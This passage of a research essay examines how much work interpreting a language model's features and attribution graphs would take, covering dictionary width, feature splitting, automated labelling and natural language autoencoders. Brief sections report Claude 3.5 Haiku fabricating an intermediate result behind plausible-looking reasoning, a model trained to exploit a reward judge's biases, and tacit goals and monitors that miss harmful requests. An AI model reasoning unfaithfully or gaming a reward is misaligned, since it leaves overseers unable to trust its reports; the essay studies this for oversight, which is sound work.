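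When the dictionary got wider and the number of active features stayed the same, the predictable part of the error shrank and the unpredictable part hardly changed. One interpretation is that the predictable part includes features that wider dictionaries learn, and that much of the unpredictable part is error the autoencoder introduces. But the two parts differ less than this suggests. New dictionaries trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part. Shi and colleagues also point out that predictable structure needn't consist of interpretable features, and that the part the formula can't predict may contain some features.

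Engels and colleagues' curve of error against dictionary width levels off at 18.6% of the variance for one Gemma layer. This is close to the 17.7% for GPT-4, though the models and settings differ. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes such a floor as variance that no dictionary can capture at a given number of active features. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, because the floor comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the widths tested so far.

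None of this shows whether the missing features are readable or alien, because researchers can't look at the texts that activate a feature until they have isolated it.

Some evidence suggests that dictionaries miss readable features. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on a model that predicts chess moves, then tested whether the dictionaries found facts about the board, such as which piece is on which square. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best single entries scored 0.48 on average at identifying these facts. Simple classifiers, each trained to find one fact, scored 0.98. The model had the information in an accessible form, and any chess player would understand it, but the dictionaries had isolated only some of it.

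The coffee shops would be readable too. But dictionaries are good at finding features that are fairly common, lie along a single direction and are inactive on most tokens. An alien concept that met those conditions would probably appear in the dictionary, but one that didn't meet them could be in the error along with the coffee shops.

The amount of unexplained variance is also a poor guide to what the missing part does. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split the vector for a concept in a proprietary model into two components. The smaller one typically held 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the corresponding component of another concept put that second concept among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the larger component did so in 5%. A dictionary that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained could therefore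 be missing anywhere from very little to most of what matters.

### How long would the reading take?

A person who could read and understand one feature per minute would get through 120,000 features in a working year of 2,000 hours. At that rate, the 34 million entries in the largest Claude dictionary would take about 283 years, or 100 years if the dead ones were skipped. A billion features would take about 8,300 years.

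A minute per feature is optimistic. Understanding the code-error feature in Claude took a series of experiments, and at an hour per feature, even the 12 million entries in use would take one reader 6,000 years. But the work is easy to divide. A thousand readers at a minute per feature could finish a billion in a little over eight years. That would be very expensive but not absurd for an important technology. However, they would have covered only one layer of the model, and its developer would have replaced it long before they finished.

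### Is every entry a separate feature?

These totals treat each dictionary entry as one feature, which is probably wrong. In a larger dictionary, several more specific entries often replace a single broad one, which researchers call feature splitting. The smallest Claude dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. The larger dictionaries also contained features that seemed new, such as a group about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest.

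Some splits follow distinctions that the model makes, but the training objective can also favour splitting when there is no further distinction to capture. Makelov and colleagues (2025) showed this with artificial data made up of two round clouds of points, where the correct number of features was two. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 entries scored better on reconstruction and sparsity combined than the best possible dictionary with two entries.

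They found something similar in GPT-2 small. At least ten dictionary entries shared a single binary fact about position, and each was active on a small set of prompts with nothing obvious in common. Anyone who studied only one of these entries might well have mistaken it for an alien concept, when it was one piece of a simple feature that the dictionary had split.

Entries can also have gaps. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that was active on words beginning with S but not on "short", because the entry for "short" had taken over that information. They call this absorption, and found more of it in wider dictionaries. The sparsity penalty encourages absorption because it rises with the total strength of the active entries. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length one and are both present at strength 1. Using both entries adds 2 to the total strength,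 while a single entry pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same activation at a strength of 1.41. A dictionary can also have too few entries, since narrow dictionaries merge features that tend to occur together.

Leask and colleagues (2025) found no width, large or small, at which the dictionaries they studied gave a basic set of units. Entries at one width could be written as combinations of entries at another. New York City may be one entry in a wide dictionary and two in a narrow one, and there is no reason to regard either count as correct. Even at the same width, the entries depend partly on the random numbers used to start training.

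There is also no obvious width at which to stop. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with one active entry, because it would have an entry for every possible direction. Such a dictionary would be useless for understanding the model, but its possibility means that the floor in their formula can't hold at every width, though it may hold at any width that is practical to train.

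He and colleagues found a case where extra width didn't help even in practice. On the outputs of Qwen3's attention layers, which move information between tokens, dictionaries with 65,000 entries preserved the model's predictions less reliably than those with 16,000. The researchers suggested splitting and absorption as possible causes.

### Many entries for one curve

Splitting may be especially wasteful when a model represents something continuous. Engels and colleagues found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and do the same with the months. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model represents the number of characters in a line of text as a position along a curve. Each dictionary entry has only one direction, which matches only one point on a curve. The dictionary can cover the rest of the curve with more entries, each active near its own point.

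A circle of radius one shows why training might keep adding entries. Suppose *N* entries point to evenly spaced places on it and only the nearest is active. The worst case is a point halfway between two entries, 180/*N* degrees from each, and the share of its squared length left unexplained is

$$\sin^2(180^\circ/N)$$

With 8 entries this is 15%, with 16 it is 3.8%, and with 32 it is 1%. Adding more entries always helps, although the circle has only two dimensions.

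Four entries, pointing up, down, left and right, could rebuild every point exactly if two were active at a time. But the strengths of those two would add up to as much as 1.41, while a single nearby entry would have a strength of at most 1. A penalty on total strength can therefore favour the tiles.

The number of entries needed grows quickly with dimension. If a curve takes 32 entries, a surface covered equally finely takes about 1,000, and a three-dimensional structure about 33,000. A thousand such three-dimensional structures would fill the largest Claude dictionary. These figures are only illustrative, but Bhalla and colleagues (2026) tried five dictionary designs on the model Llama-3.1-8B and found that all five used far more entries on each curved structure than the structure had dimensions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), by researchers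 at the AI company Goodfire, examines the consequences for wider dictionaries. A manifold here is a continuous curve or surface of this kind.

The number of features in a curve depends partly on how a feature is defined. According to Anthropic's update, every point on the curve gives a direction with a fixed meaning, so counting each direction gives infinitely many features, but the whole curve can also be counted as one. Olah thought counting it as one was more natural if the points in between also meant something, for example if the model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday.

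A dictionary can also have many entries for something that hardly matters. Braun and colleagues (2024) found one with 593 entries for a direction that had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token, while a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output had two entries for it.

A reader who recognised 30 entries as positions along one curve could read them together. This table shows how many working years one person would need, at a minute per feature or per family of related features:

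| Entries | Read singly | In families of 10 | In families of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 34 million | 283 | 28 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 8,333 | 833 | 83 |

Families of both sizes exist, as San Francisco's eleven entries and the 593 redundant ones show, but single examples are weak evidence about the average. The largest Claude dictionary has about twelve times as many entries in use as the smallest. If every entry in the smallest had split into eleven, the largest would have had almost no room for anything new.

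Identifying many of the splits doesn't save any reading, either. An entry for one London borough may be a piece of a broader London feature, but a reader still learns something from it that they wouldn't learn from the broader feature. The savings come from tiles and from splits that correspond to nothing in the model. As a rough guess, a tenfold reduction seems plausible to me. That would let a hundred readers cover a dictionary of a billion entries in about eight years, not counting any time spent on pairs of features. Dictionaries that arrange their entries from coarse to fine might make the families easier to find.

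Reading by family also has a drawback, because someone who reads a hundred entries under one label could easily miss the one that matters. Templeton and colleagues worried that some results might change if a dictionary grouped the fine-grained concepts related to dishonesty differently.

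## How much do interactions between features add?

A reader who had correctly labelled every feature in a model still wouldn't know how the model gets from a question to an answer. Suppose the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and its features for Dallas, Texas, state capitals and Austin are all active. The model may have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital. Or it may have memorised that "Austin" follows sentences like this one, with the Texas feature active only because the text is about Texas. The same features are active in both cases, so to tell them apart, the reader has to know which features influenced which others.

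If every pair of features needed separate study, the job would be hopeless. The 34 million entries in the largest Claude dictionary make

$$\frac{34{,}000{,}000 \times 33{,}999{,}999}{2} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{14}$$

possible pairs. At a minute per pair, one reader would need nearly five billion working years.

But most pairs hardly ever matter. Fewer than 300 of those entries are active on an average token, and 300 features make only about 45,000 pairs. With 5.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> possible pairs, an average pair is active together about once in 13 billion tokens. Related features are active together far more often than that, so most other pairs must be active together even less often.

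That dictionary also covers only one layer, and features act directly on features in later layers, not on others in their own layer. So counting real connections requires features from every layer, which a method Anthropic published in 2025 provides.

### Following one answer through the model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. In the paper's introductory example, the Dallas question, the researchers gave the model the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin".

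The researchers first replaced the model's neurons with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million readable features, keeping the attention layers. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts the neurons' output from their input, so its features can replace the neurons' computation.

On its own, the substitute is only a rough copy of the original model. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best version made the same top prediction as the original on only half of the test prompts, though these excluded the easiest ones. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add the reconstruction error back in at every layer. They also reuse the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two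 work in the same way.

With the attention patterns fixed, the influence of one feature on a later one is a simple product. If feature *s* has strength $a_s$ and its connection to feature *t* has weight $w_{s \to t}$, then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

and the total input to *t* is the sum of these influences. In an invented example, a Texas feature at strength 4 with a weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the input of a "say Austin" feature. A "say a capital" feature at strength 3 with a weight of 0.4 adds 1.2, and the reconstruction error takes away 0.2. The total is 3, and Texas supplied most of it.

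Haiku's transcoder has about 235 active features per token, so a ten-token prompt like this one has about 2,350 active features, which form about 2.8 million pairs. A feature can influence only features in later layers, at the same or later tokens, which leaves about 1.5 million pairs. This fits with Ameisen and colleagues' remark that even short prompts can produce millions of connections.

Nobody can read a graph of that size, so a program prunes it. Since a feature can matter through long chains of others, the program adds up the influence along paths of every length. Let *M* be a table of direct influences, ignoring signs and scaled so that the inputs to each feature add up to 1. Then $M^2$ gives the influence along two-step paths, $M^3$ along three-step paths, and so on. The total is

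$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

where *I* is the table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The program keeps what has the most influence on the answer. With the usual settings, this removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explanation. (A node is anything in the graph: a feature on a particular token, a word of the prompt, an error or a possible output.) For a prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues show what different amounts of pruning do to a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes the remaining graph accounts for:

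| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

The last 99 nodes add only 0.04, so there is a long tail of small contributions and no obvious place to stop.

The researchers then group features by hand, since automatic grouping didn't work well enough. In the Dallas graph they put several Texas features together, including one for law and government in Texas, because for this prompt it only matters that they stand for Texas. In the finished diagram, one route goes from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "say a capital" to "say Austin". Another goes directly from Dallas to Austin, so both explanations at the start of this section were partly right.

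Finally, the researchers tested the diagram on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital. They also asked the same question about Oakland, noted which features stood for California, and swapped those in for the Texas features in the Dallas prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". This is the most convincing test, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce Sacramento.

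The tests are coarse, though, because they change whole groups of features at once, usually by pushing them to a negative value they would never reach naturally. On a finer test, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence a graph assigns to one feature over a later one and the effect of switching off the earlier feature. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later.

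### What a graph costs and what it leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. When a graph does give insight, a trained reader can sometimes spot an important mechanism in under ten minutes, but understanding the overall picture usually takes one to two hours, plus time for testing. In a summary of the research, Anthropic estimated a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made software for drawing the graphs public, so drawing them is now fairly easy and most of the remaining work is in understanding them.

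Some graphs fail because of reconstruction error. When someone asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse.

Others fail because the method takes the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and it correctly answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature that was active just after the letter B in the question. It left out how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step worked by directing the model's attention. The researchers describe their graphs as "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind. Attention is harder to trace because it depends on both a feature at one token and a feature at another. With 235 features active at each token, there could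 be up to about 55,000 combinations for every pair of tokens.

The failures on three-quarters of prompts are weak evidence for the volume problem, because many of them come from gaps in the tools, which better tools might close. The time the successes take is better evidence. A schoolchild could understand every group in the Dallas diagram, but a specialist needs an hour or two to explain one word of output. Lindsey and colleagues say that "massive complexity", even in simple contexts, was their most consistent finding.

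### One prompt or all prompts

The Dallas graph supports a claim about one sentence. It doesn't show what the Texas features do in a legal document or a country song, and a graph for a similar sentence may contain different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the contexts, and the features seemed to get narrower as the transcoder got larger.

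An alternative is to read the weights between features directly, since part of each connection is the same on every prompt. If *s* adds the directions $d_{s,\ell}$ to the model's activity at the layers ℓ between the two features, and *t* responds to the direction $e_t$, the fixed part of the weight is

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell} d_{s,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

This number measures how far what *s* writes overlaps with what *t* reads. (The rest of the connection runs through attention and changes with the prompt.)

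The difficulty is interference, this time between weights. Because directions overlap, nearly every feature has some weight to nearly every later one, including those it is never active with in practice. As a rough estimate, two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.016. But among 30 million random directions, about 47,000 would have a cosine with any given one larger than 0.05, positive or negative. A genuine connection of that strength would be very hard to find among them. On a single token with 235 active features, we would expect less than one chance overlap that large. Real features aren't random directions, but this is a good reason to expect single prompts to be much easier to read than the weights as a whole.

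Ameisen and colleagues saw the problem with a feature in their 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of its strongest connections had no clear relation to games. They then multiplied each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

$$V_{st} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over a large sample of text. If two features are never active together, the result is zero and the connection disappears. Many more of the top connections then made sense, and a connection to a feature for ultimate frisbee remained. However, some connections with tiny weights now ranked among the top only because their features often occur together.

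The correction also deletes some connections that matter. Haiku's features for being unable to answer a question are on by default, and its features for familiar people, such as Michael Jordan, switch them off. When this suppression works, the two kinds of feature aren't active together, so the formula counts the connection between them as interference. But researchers need that connection to understand why the model invented an answer.

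The researchers had more success with a small subject, the addition of two numbers from 0 to 99. It has only 10,000 possible problems, so they could test features on all of them. Most of the connections between the relevant features made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promotes sums ending in 5.

Even here, they had mislabelled some features when they relied only on examples of text. They thought the 6-plus-9 feature represented sums ending in 5, because such sums came next in the examples. Checking every problem exposed the mistake. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so similar mistakes about refusal features would be harder to catch.

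### From the parts to the whole

In his informal notes, *Collection of some mech interp knowledge about transformers*, Heimersheim observes that one dictionary feature seems to affect more features in the following layers than people can easily understand. He adds that a circuit of a few components doesn't explain a behaviour, and that adding more components improves the explanation only gradually. The acronym graph above shows much the same pattern.

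He takes this as a sign that researchers are using the wrong units, not that models are impossible to untangle. Feature splitting shows how the wrong units could inflate the number of connections. If two connected features each split into eleven, as the San Francisco feature did, one connection can become 121. Splitting therefore complicates a map of interactions more than a list of features, and undoing it would save more work on the map.

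Cross-layer transcoders already remove some of the excess. When Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer, and the average path through the graph fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the shorter graph may be less accurate. In the longer one, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, and if the model really works that way, the shorter graph hides that interaction.

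Even with better units, researchers would still need to work out how to turn understandable pieces into an understanding of the whole model, a question Olah raised in Anthropic's July 2024 notes. He expected this to remain as a final challenge after researchers had dealt with the technical obstacles, though he thought they could start on it before then.

The refusal features in Haiku suggest how we might begin to understand a whole model. Lindsey and colleagues found that many features for particular kinds of harm feed into general features for harmful requests, so one sentence can describe a large number of connections. If most of a model's interactions fall into patterns like this, a reader needs to learn only the patterns and can look up the rest. But if most are small exceptions, the reader has to study them one by one. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. Researchers are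 trying to train models with fewer connections and to automate the analysis of circuits.

### Answers that take many tokens

An attribution graph explains one output token, but the behaviour that worries developers may unfold over thousands. A single graph can sometimes trace a token back to features that were active several words earlier. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku write a second line to rhyme with "grab it", and it ended the line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found planned words like these in about half of the poems they examined.

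Longer answers take more work to explain. At two hours per graph, explaining every token of a 500-token answer would take 1,000 hours, or half a working year. A 10,000-token chain of reasoning would take ten working years. Most tokens don't need such close study, and people can read the model's written reasoning without any graph. But that reasoning isn't always reliable. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues found Haiku working backwards from a target answer and making up an intermediate result to fit. Its written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation, so a reader who studied only suspicious-looking tokens would have missed it.

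Anthropic expects that tracing thousands of words will need better methods and perhaps help from AI. Barez and colleagues warn that larger models may develop reasoning that researchers can't yet trace. For interactions, I think the length of answers is a more serious volume problem than the 5.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> possible feature pairs, because most of those pairs never occur, while a full trace has to cover every token in a long answer.

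### Could some knowledge be in no feature?

A catalogue of every feature in a model would miss any knowledge or aims that aren't stored in features. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations, where some part of a system stands for a thing, from tacit ones, where the system behaves as if it knew something that no part of it stands for. A chess player might look at an internal picture of the board before moving a knight, but something still has to turn that picture into a legal move. If applying each rule meant looking up another rule, the process would never end, so some part of the system must act correctly without looking anything up.

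Goals can be tacit too. A bacterium behaves in ways that tend to spread its genes, but no part of it represents that goal. A chess program that chooses a move by searching millions of continuations stores the move, but it may not store the reason anywhere, because the reason is the whole search. If a language model pursued a dangerous goal in this way, inspectors could read every feature and find none that represents it. Claude's knowledge of coffee shops might also be tacit, in which case some of the supposedly missing features don't exist.

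I would count this as a third problem, different from alien concepts and not quite the same as having too many features. Anyone can understand the aim once somebody states it, but even a reader with unlimited time could finish the list of features without finding it.

The best reply is that the knowledge must still be somewhere in the model, and interactions between features are the obvious place to look. No single feature in Haiku contains the method for adding two numbers, and researchers found it by tracing how features for final digits and rough sizes combine. Flexible planning also seems likely to leave explicit traces, since a planner has to compare alternatives, as Haiku did with "rabbit" and "habit".

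One experiment by Lindsey and colleagues supports both the worry and the reply. They studied a model that other researchers had trained to score well with an automated judge, which had known biases such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The model had explicit features for these biases, and they were active in every conversation in which it played the assistant, so in this case the catalogue of features included the hidden aim. But when someone asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the strongest push towards "chocolate" came from features for ordinary cooking topics, such as herbs, rather than through the bias features. Training had connected those cooking features directly to the word.

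A reader checking labels would have found nothing wrong with a herb feature. The researchers found the connection by tracing the interactions, so the reply holds in this case. Suppressing the explicit bias features also changed the answer to "vegetables", so the catalogue would have been useful even though it was incomplete.

The reply also implies that much of the third problem is a problem of volume. A tacit aim might depend on thousands of connections, each as easy to understand as the one from herbs to chocolate, and an inspector would have to notice their combined effect.

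## How many features can be put into words?

Nobody could label millions of features by hand, so researchers have language models do it. The procedure dates from 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model. Researchers soon also applied the procedure to dictionary features, and its basic steps have changed little. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys the methods that grew out of the 2023 work.

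### Describe, predict, score

First, a labelling model reads short texts on which the feature is most active and describes what they have in common, for example "references to the 1980s". Next, a model that sees only this description reads other texts and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions *p* and the actual activations *a*:

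$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and a score near 0 means the label is useless for predicting them.

In this invented example, the label is "coffee":

| | She | spilled | coffee | on | the | coffin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
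| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Predicted from the label | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The label scores 0.88, which would usually count as very good, even though it doesn't indicate that the feature is active on coffins. Without coffins in the test text, the label would have scored a perfect 1.

Many newer tests are easier. The predicting model only has to identify which texts in a mixture activate the feature, not how strongly or on which token.

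Only about 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons (0.3%) had labels that scored 0.8 or more on the original test. If neurons take part in many unrelated features, as superposition implies, most of them have no short description.

Templeton and colleagues labelled 100 random features from their smallest Claude dictionary and 100 random neurons, and the features scored significantly higher on average. For 82% of the features they checked, even the most similar neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so the features mostly did not duplicate individual neurons.

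In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) drew 10,000 features from a million-entry dictionary for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. After filtering, 2,061 features remained, and 1,347 of those (65%) had label scores of at least 0.9.

The 65% applies only to fairly common features that need little context, because the researchers filtered out the rest before scoring. A feature had to be active in at least 15 places in 2 million tokens of text. It also had to stay active on most of its examples when the researchers cut them to about 20 tokens. Nearly four-fifths of the features failed one of these requirements. Those features may be just as readable, but nobody scored them. Comparing the 65% with the 0.3% also doesn't measure progress, because the tests, the labelling models and the models under study all differ.

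### What do the scores say about Olah's curve?

If Olah's curve is right, label scores should rise as models approach human level and then fall. There is little evidence on how model size affects these scores, and most of it is about neurons. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its labelling method worked poorly on larger language models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

The best human evidence from that period is about image models. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel showed people images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked them which of two new images would activate it strongly. Across nine models and more than 130,000 answers, units were no easier to read in larger models or in models trained on more data. None of the newer models had units that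 were easier to read than GoogLeNet's, which was almost ten years old.

GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the model Olah found easier to interpret than AlexNet. So the rise in interpretability he saw between those two models didn't continue, at least for single units. But a unit can become harder to read because it mixes more features, even if each feature is getting crisper. The study is therefore evidence against a simple reading of the curve, but it doesn't settle whether the underlying concepts become more or less like human ones.

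Dictionaries should be a better test, since their purpose is to separate the features. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work in which wider dictionaries had better label scores. This is evidence against the worry that wider dictionaries will turn up more and more incomprehensible features. But width is a property of the dictionary, so the result isn't direct evidence about what happens as the model becomes more capable.

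Label scores are also hard to compare over time, because they depend on the labelling and predicting models as well as on the feature. Both models keep improving, so scores could hold steady while the concepts got harder for an unaided person to grasp. Hubinger expected something like this when he argued that a reader with AI assistance might not see the second fall in Olah's curve. Researchers would have to keep the labelling and predicting models fixed, and compare features that matter equally in each model under study, to detect the fall.

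Automated scoring has mostly replaced large human studies, with people checking samples of the results. It is therefore important to know what a good score can fail to reflect.

### Features that stay silent

Some labelling mistakes, such as a label that is too broad, are hard for automated tests to catch. Suppose a feature labelled "watermelon" is active on only half of all mentions of watermelons. Every text that activates it fits the label. Random texts rarely mention watermelons, so a test that mixes activating texts with random ones will hardly ever include a mention that doesn't activate the feature.

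Tian and colleagues designed a test for such omissions. They gave a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, 15 texts that activated a feature and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They left the feature's label out of the request. In early trials, including a label had made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were often too general.

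Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 were active on no more than a fifth. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so some of the 82 may have done poorly by chance. A feature that is active on 70% of matching text would still be active on five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time. It would be active on two or fewer only about once in 600 times, so chance is a less likely explanation for the 23.

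The new texts could also have been at fault. To check, the researchers had people judge 102 samples without telling them where each came from. Some were genuine examples, some were texts written for a different feature, and 62 were new texts that had failed to activate the feature. The judges rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones, and rated only one of the 62 unrelated. So the features do fail to activate on text that looks right to people.

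This has two possible explanations. The dictionary may have split a simple concept into pieces, or a narrower entry may have absorbed part of it, as happened with the S-word feature that was inactive on "short". Alternatively, the feature may follow a real distinction that the label doesn't describe and the human judges missed. Templeton and colleagues raised this second possibility in 2024, noting that many features might represent something more specific than their examples reveal. In that case, a feature with an ordinary label might stand for an unfamiliar concept.

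Across seven dictionary designs, average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider. This favours the first explanation, since we would expect sensitivity to fall if wider dictionaries split and absorb more. Label scores rose with width, so entries in wider dictionaries are easier to describe, but their descriptions are less reliable guides to when the entries will be active.

Someone monitoring a model with an alarm on a feature for harmful requests might miss half of them, even if every request that triggered the alarm was harmful. To catch the rest, they would have to find all the other features that cover such requests, which is hard because there are so many.

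### Coffee, coffins and mixed features

Labels can also leave out things that activate a feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) uses public dictionaries for Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, to re-examine the claims made for Claude's dictionary. The title refers to a feature labelled as coffee that is also active on coffins. The two words begin with the same four letters, so the feature may respond partly to spelling. If so, the concept isn't alien, and a better label would be "coffee, and some words that look like it".

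Ronge and colleagues also object that researchers usually base labels on activating texts alone. They count a feature as readable only if changing it also has the expected effect on the output. They reproduced basic extraction and steering, but steering was sensitive to the layer, the size of the change and the context. They also had trouble telling thematically similar features apart. A label that predicts activations well may still be a poor guide to what the feature does. For example, researchers first thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5.

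Some neurons and features need more than one label. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 excerpts that strongly activated each neuron or feature, sorted them into five clusters by meaning, and had a language model describe each cluster. One GPT-2 XL neuron, which earlier work had labelled as possibly standing for a single concept, responded both to quantities and to words like "a" and "an".

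They tested the labels by having a model write ten texts to match each one and comparing these with 1,000 unrelated texts. The score is the proportion of pairs in which the matching text activates the unit more strongly:

| Units | One label | Five labels, average | Five labels, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, GPT-2 XL | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Dictionary features, GPT-2 small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
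| Dictionary features, Gemma 2 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The best of five attempts has a built-in advantage over a single attempt. Taking the best of five helped a good deal with neurons but not at all with dictionary features. That would make sense if most dictionary features stand for something closer to one concept, because the method always produces five labels and the extra ones would only divide that concept up.

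The low scores for dictionary features are harder to interpret. The formula Kopf and colleagues give counts a tie as a failure, and a sparse feature is at zero on most texts. Some of the failures may therefore be features that stayed at zero on matching text, which is the problem Tian and colleagues measured.

### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

A more worrying result comes from a control that used untrained networks. Heap and colleagues (2025), whose study Feldhus and Kopf include in their survey, trained dictionaries on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. They ran the same automated labelling on both, and features from the random networks earned scores similar to those from the trained ones.

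A random network turns different words into different activations, and it tends to turn the same word into similar ones. A dictionary trained on these activations can therefore contain an entry that is active on "coffee", and the labelling model will correctly describe it as a coffee feature. But the pattern comes from the text, and the network has no concept of coffee that could help it predict anything.

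So a high pass rate can't show that a model thinks in human concepts, because networks with no learned concepts can also achieve one. The random-network control doesn't show that the labels on trained models are wrong. Interventions are better evidence than pass rates. Forcing up the code-error feature made Claude invent an error message, and no intervention could make a random network produce a sensible one. Pass rates would be more informative if researchers counted only features with a demonstrated effect on behaviour and also reported the rate for a random network.

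But choosing features by their effects can favour ones that depend on the random starting point of training. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several dictionaries on the same model from different starting points. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most influential features in one dictionary had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This happened because a single direction accounted for nearly all the variance in the activations. Each dictionary rebuilt that direction from a different set of features, which then dominated the ranking. When the researchers removed the direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. Without this correction, a reader who starts with the most influential features may label many that another dictionary wouldn't contain.

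### Describing a whole activation in English

Labelling features one at a time works only if the dictionary has found the right features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't use a dictionary. Like the tool described earlier, a natural language autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of a model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation as if it were a word in its prompt and describes the activation in fewer than 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from this description alone.

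If the two copies start training without preparation, the verbalizer produces nonsense. The researchers therefore began by training both parts on summaries of text written by another Claude model. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor could rebuild the activation more accurately. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

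$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

where *h* is the original activation, $\hat h$ the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ the average activation. After the summaries, it was around 0.3 to 0.4. By the end of training, it had reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models, including Opus 4.6. That still leaves an error about 45% to 63% as long as the activation's typical distance from the average, since variance depends on the square of length.

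The descriptions seem to capture something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the "grab it" rhyme that Lindsey and colleagues had used with Haiku, and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's activity strongly enough, the model ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

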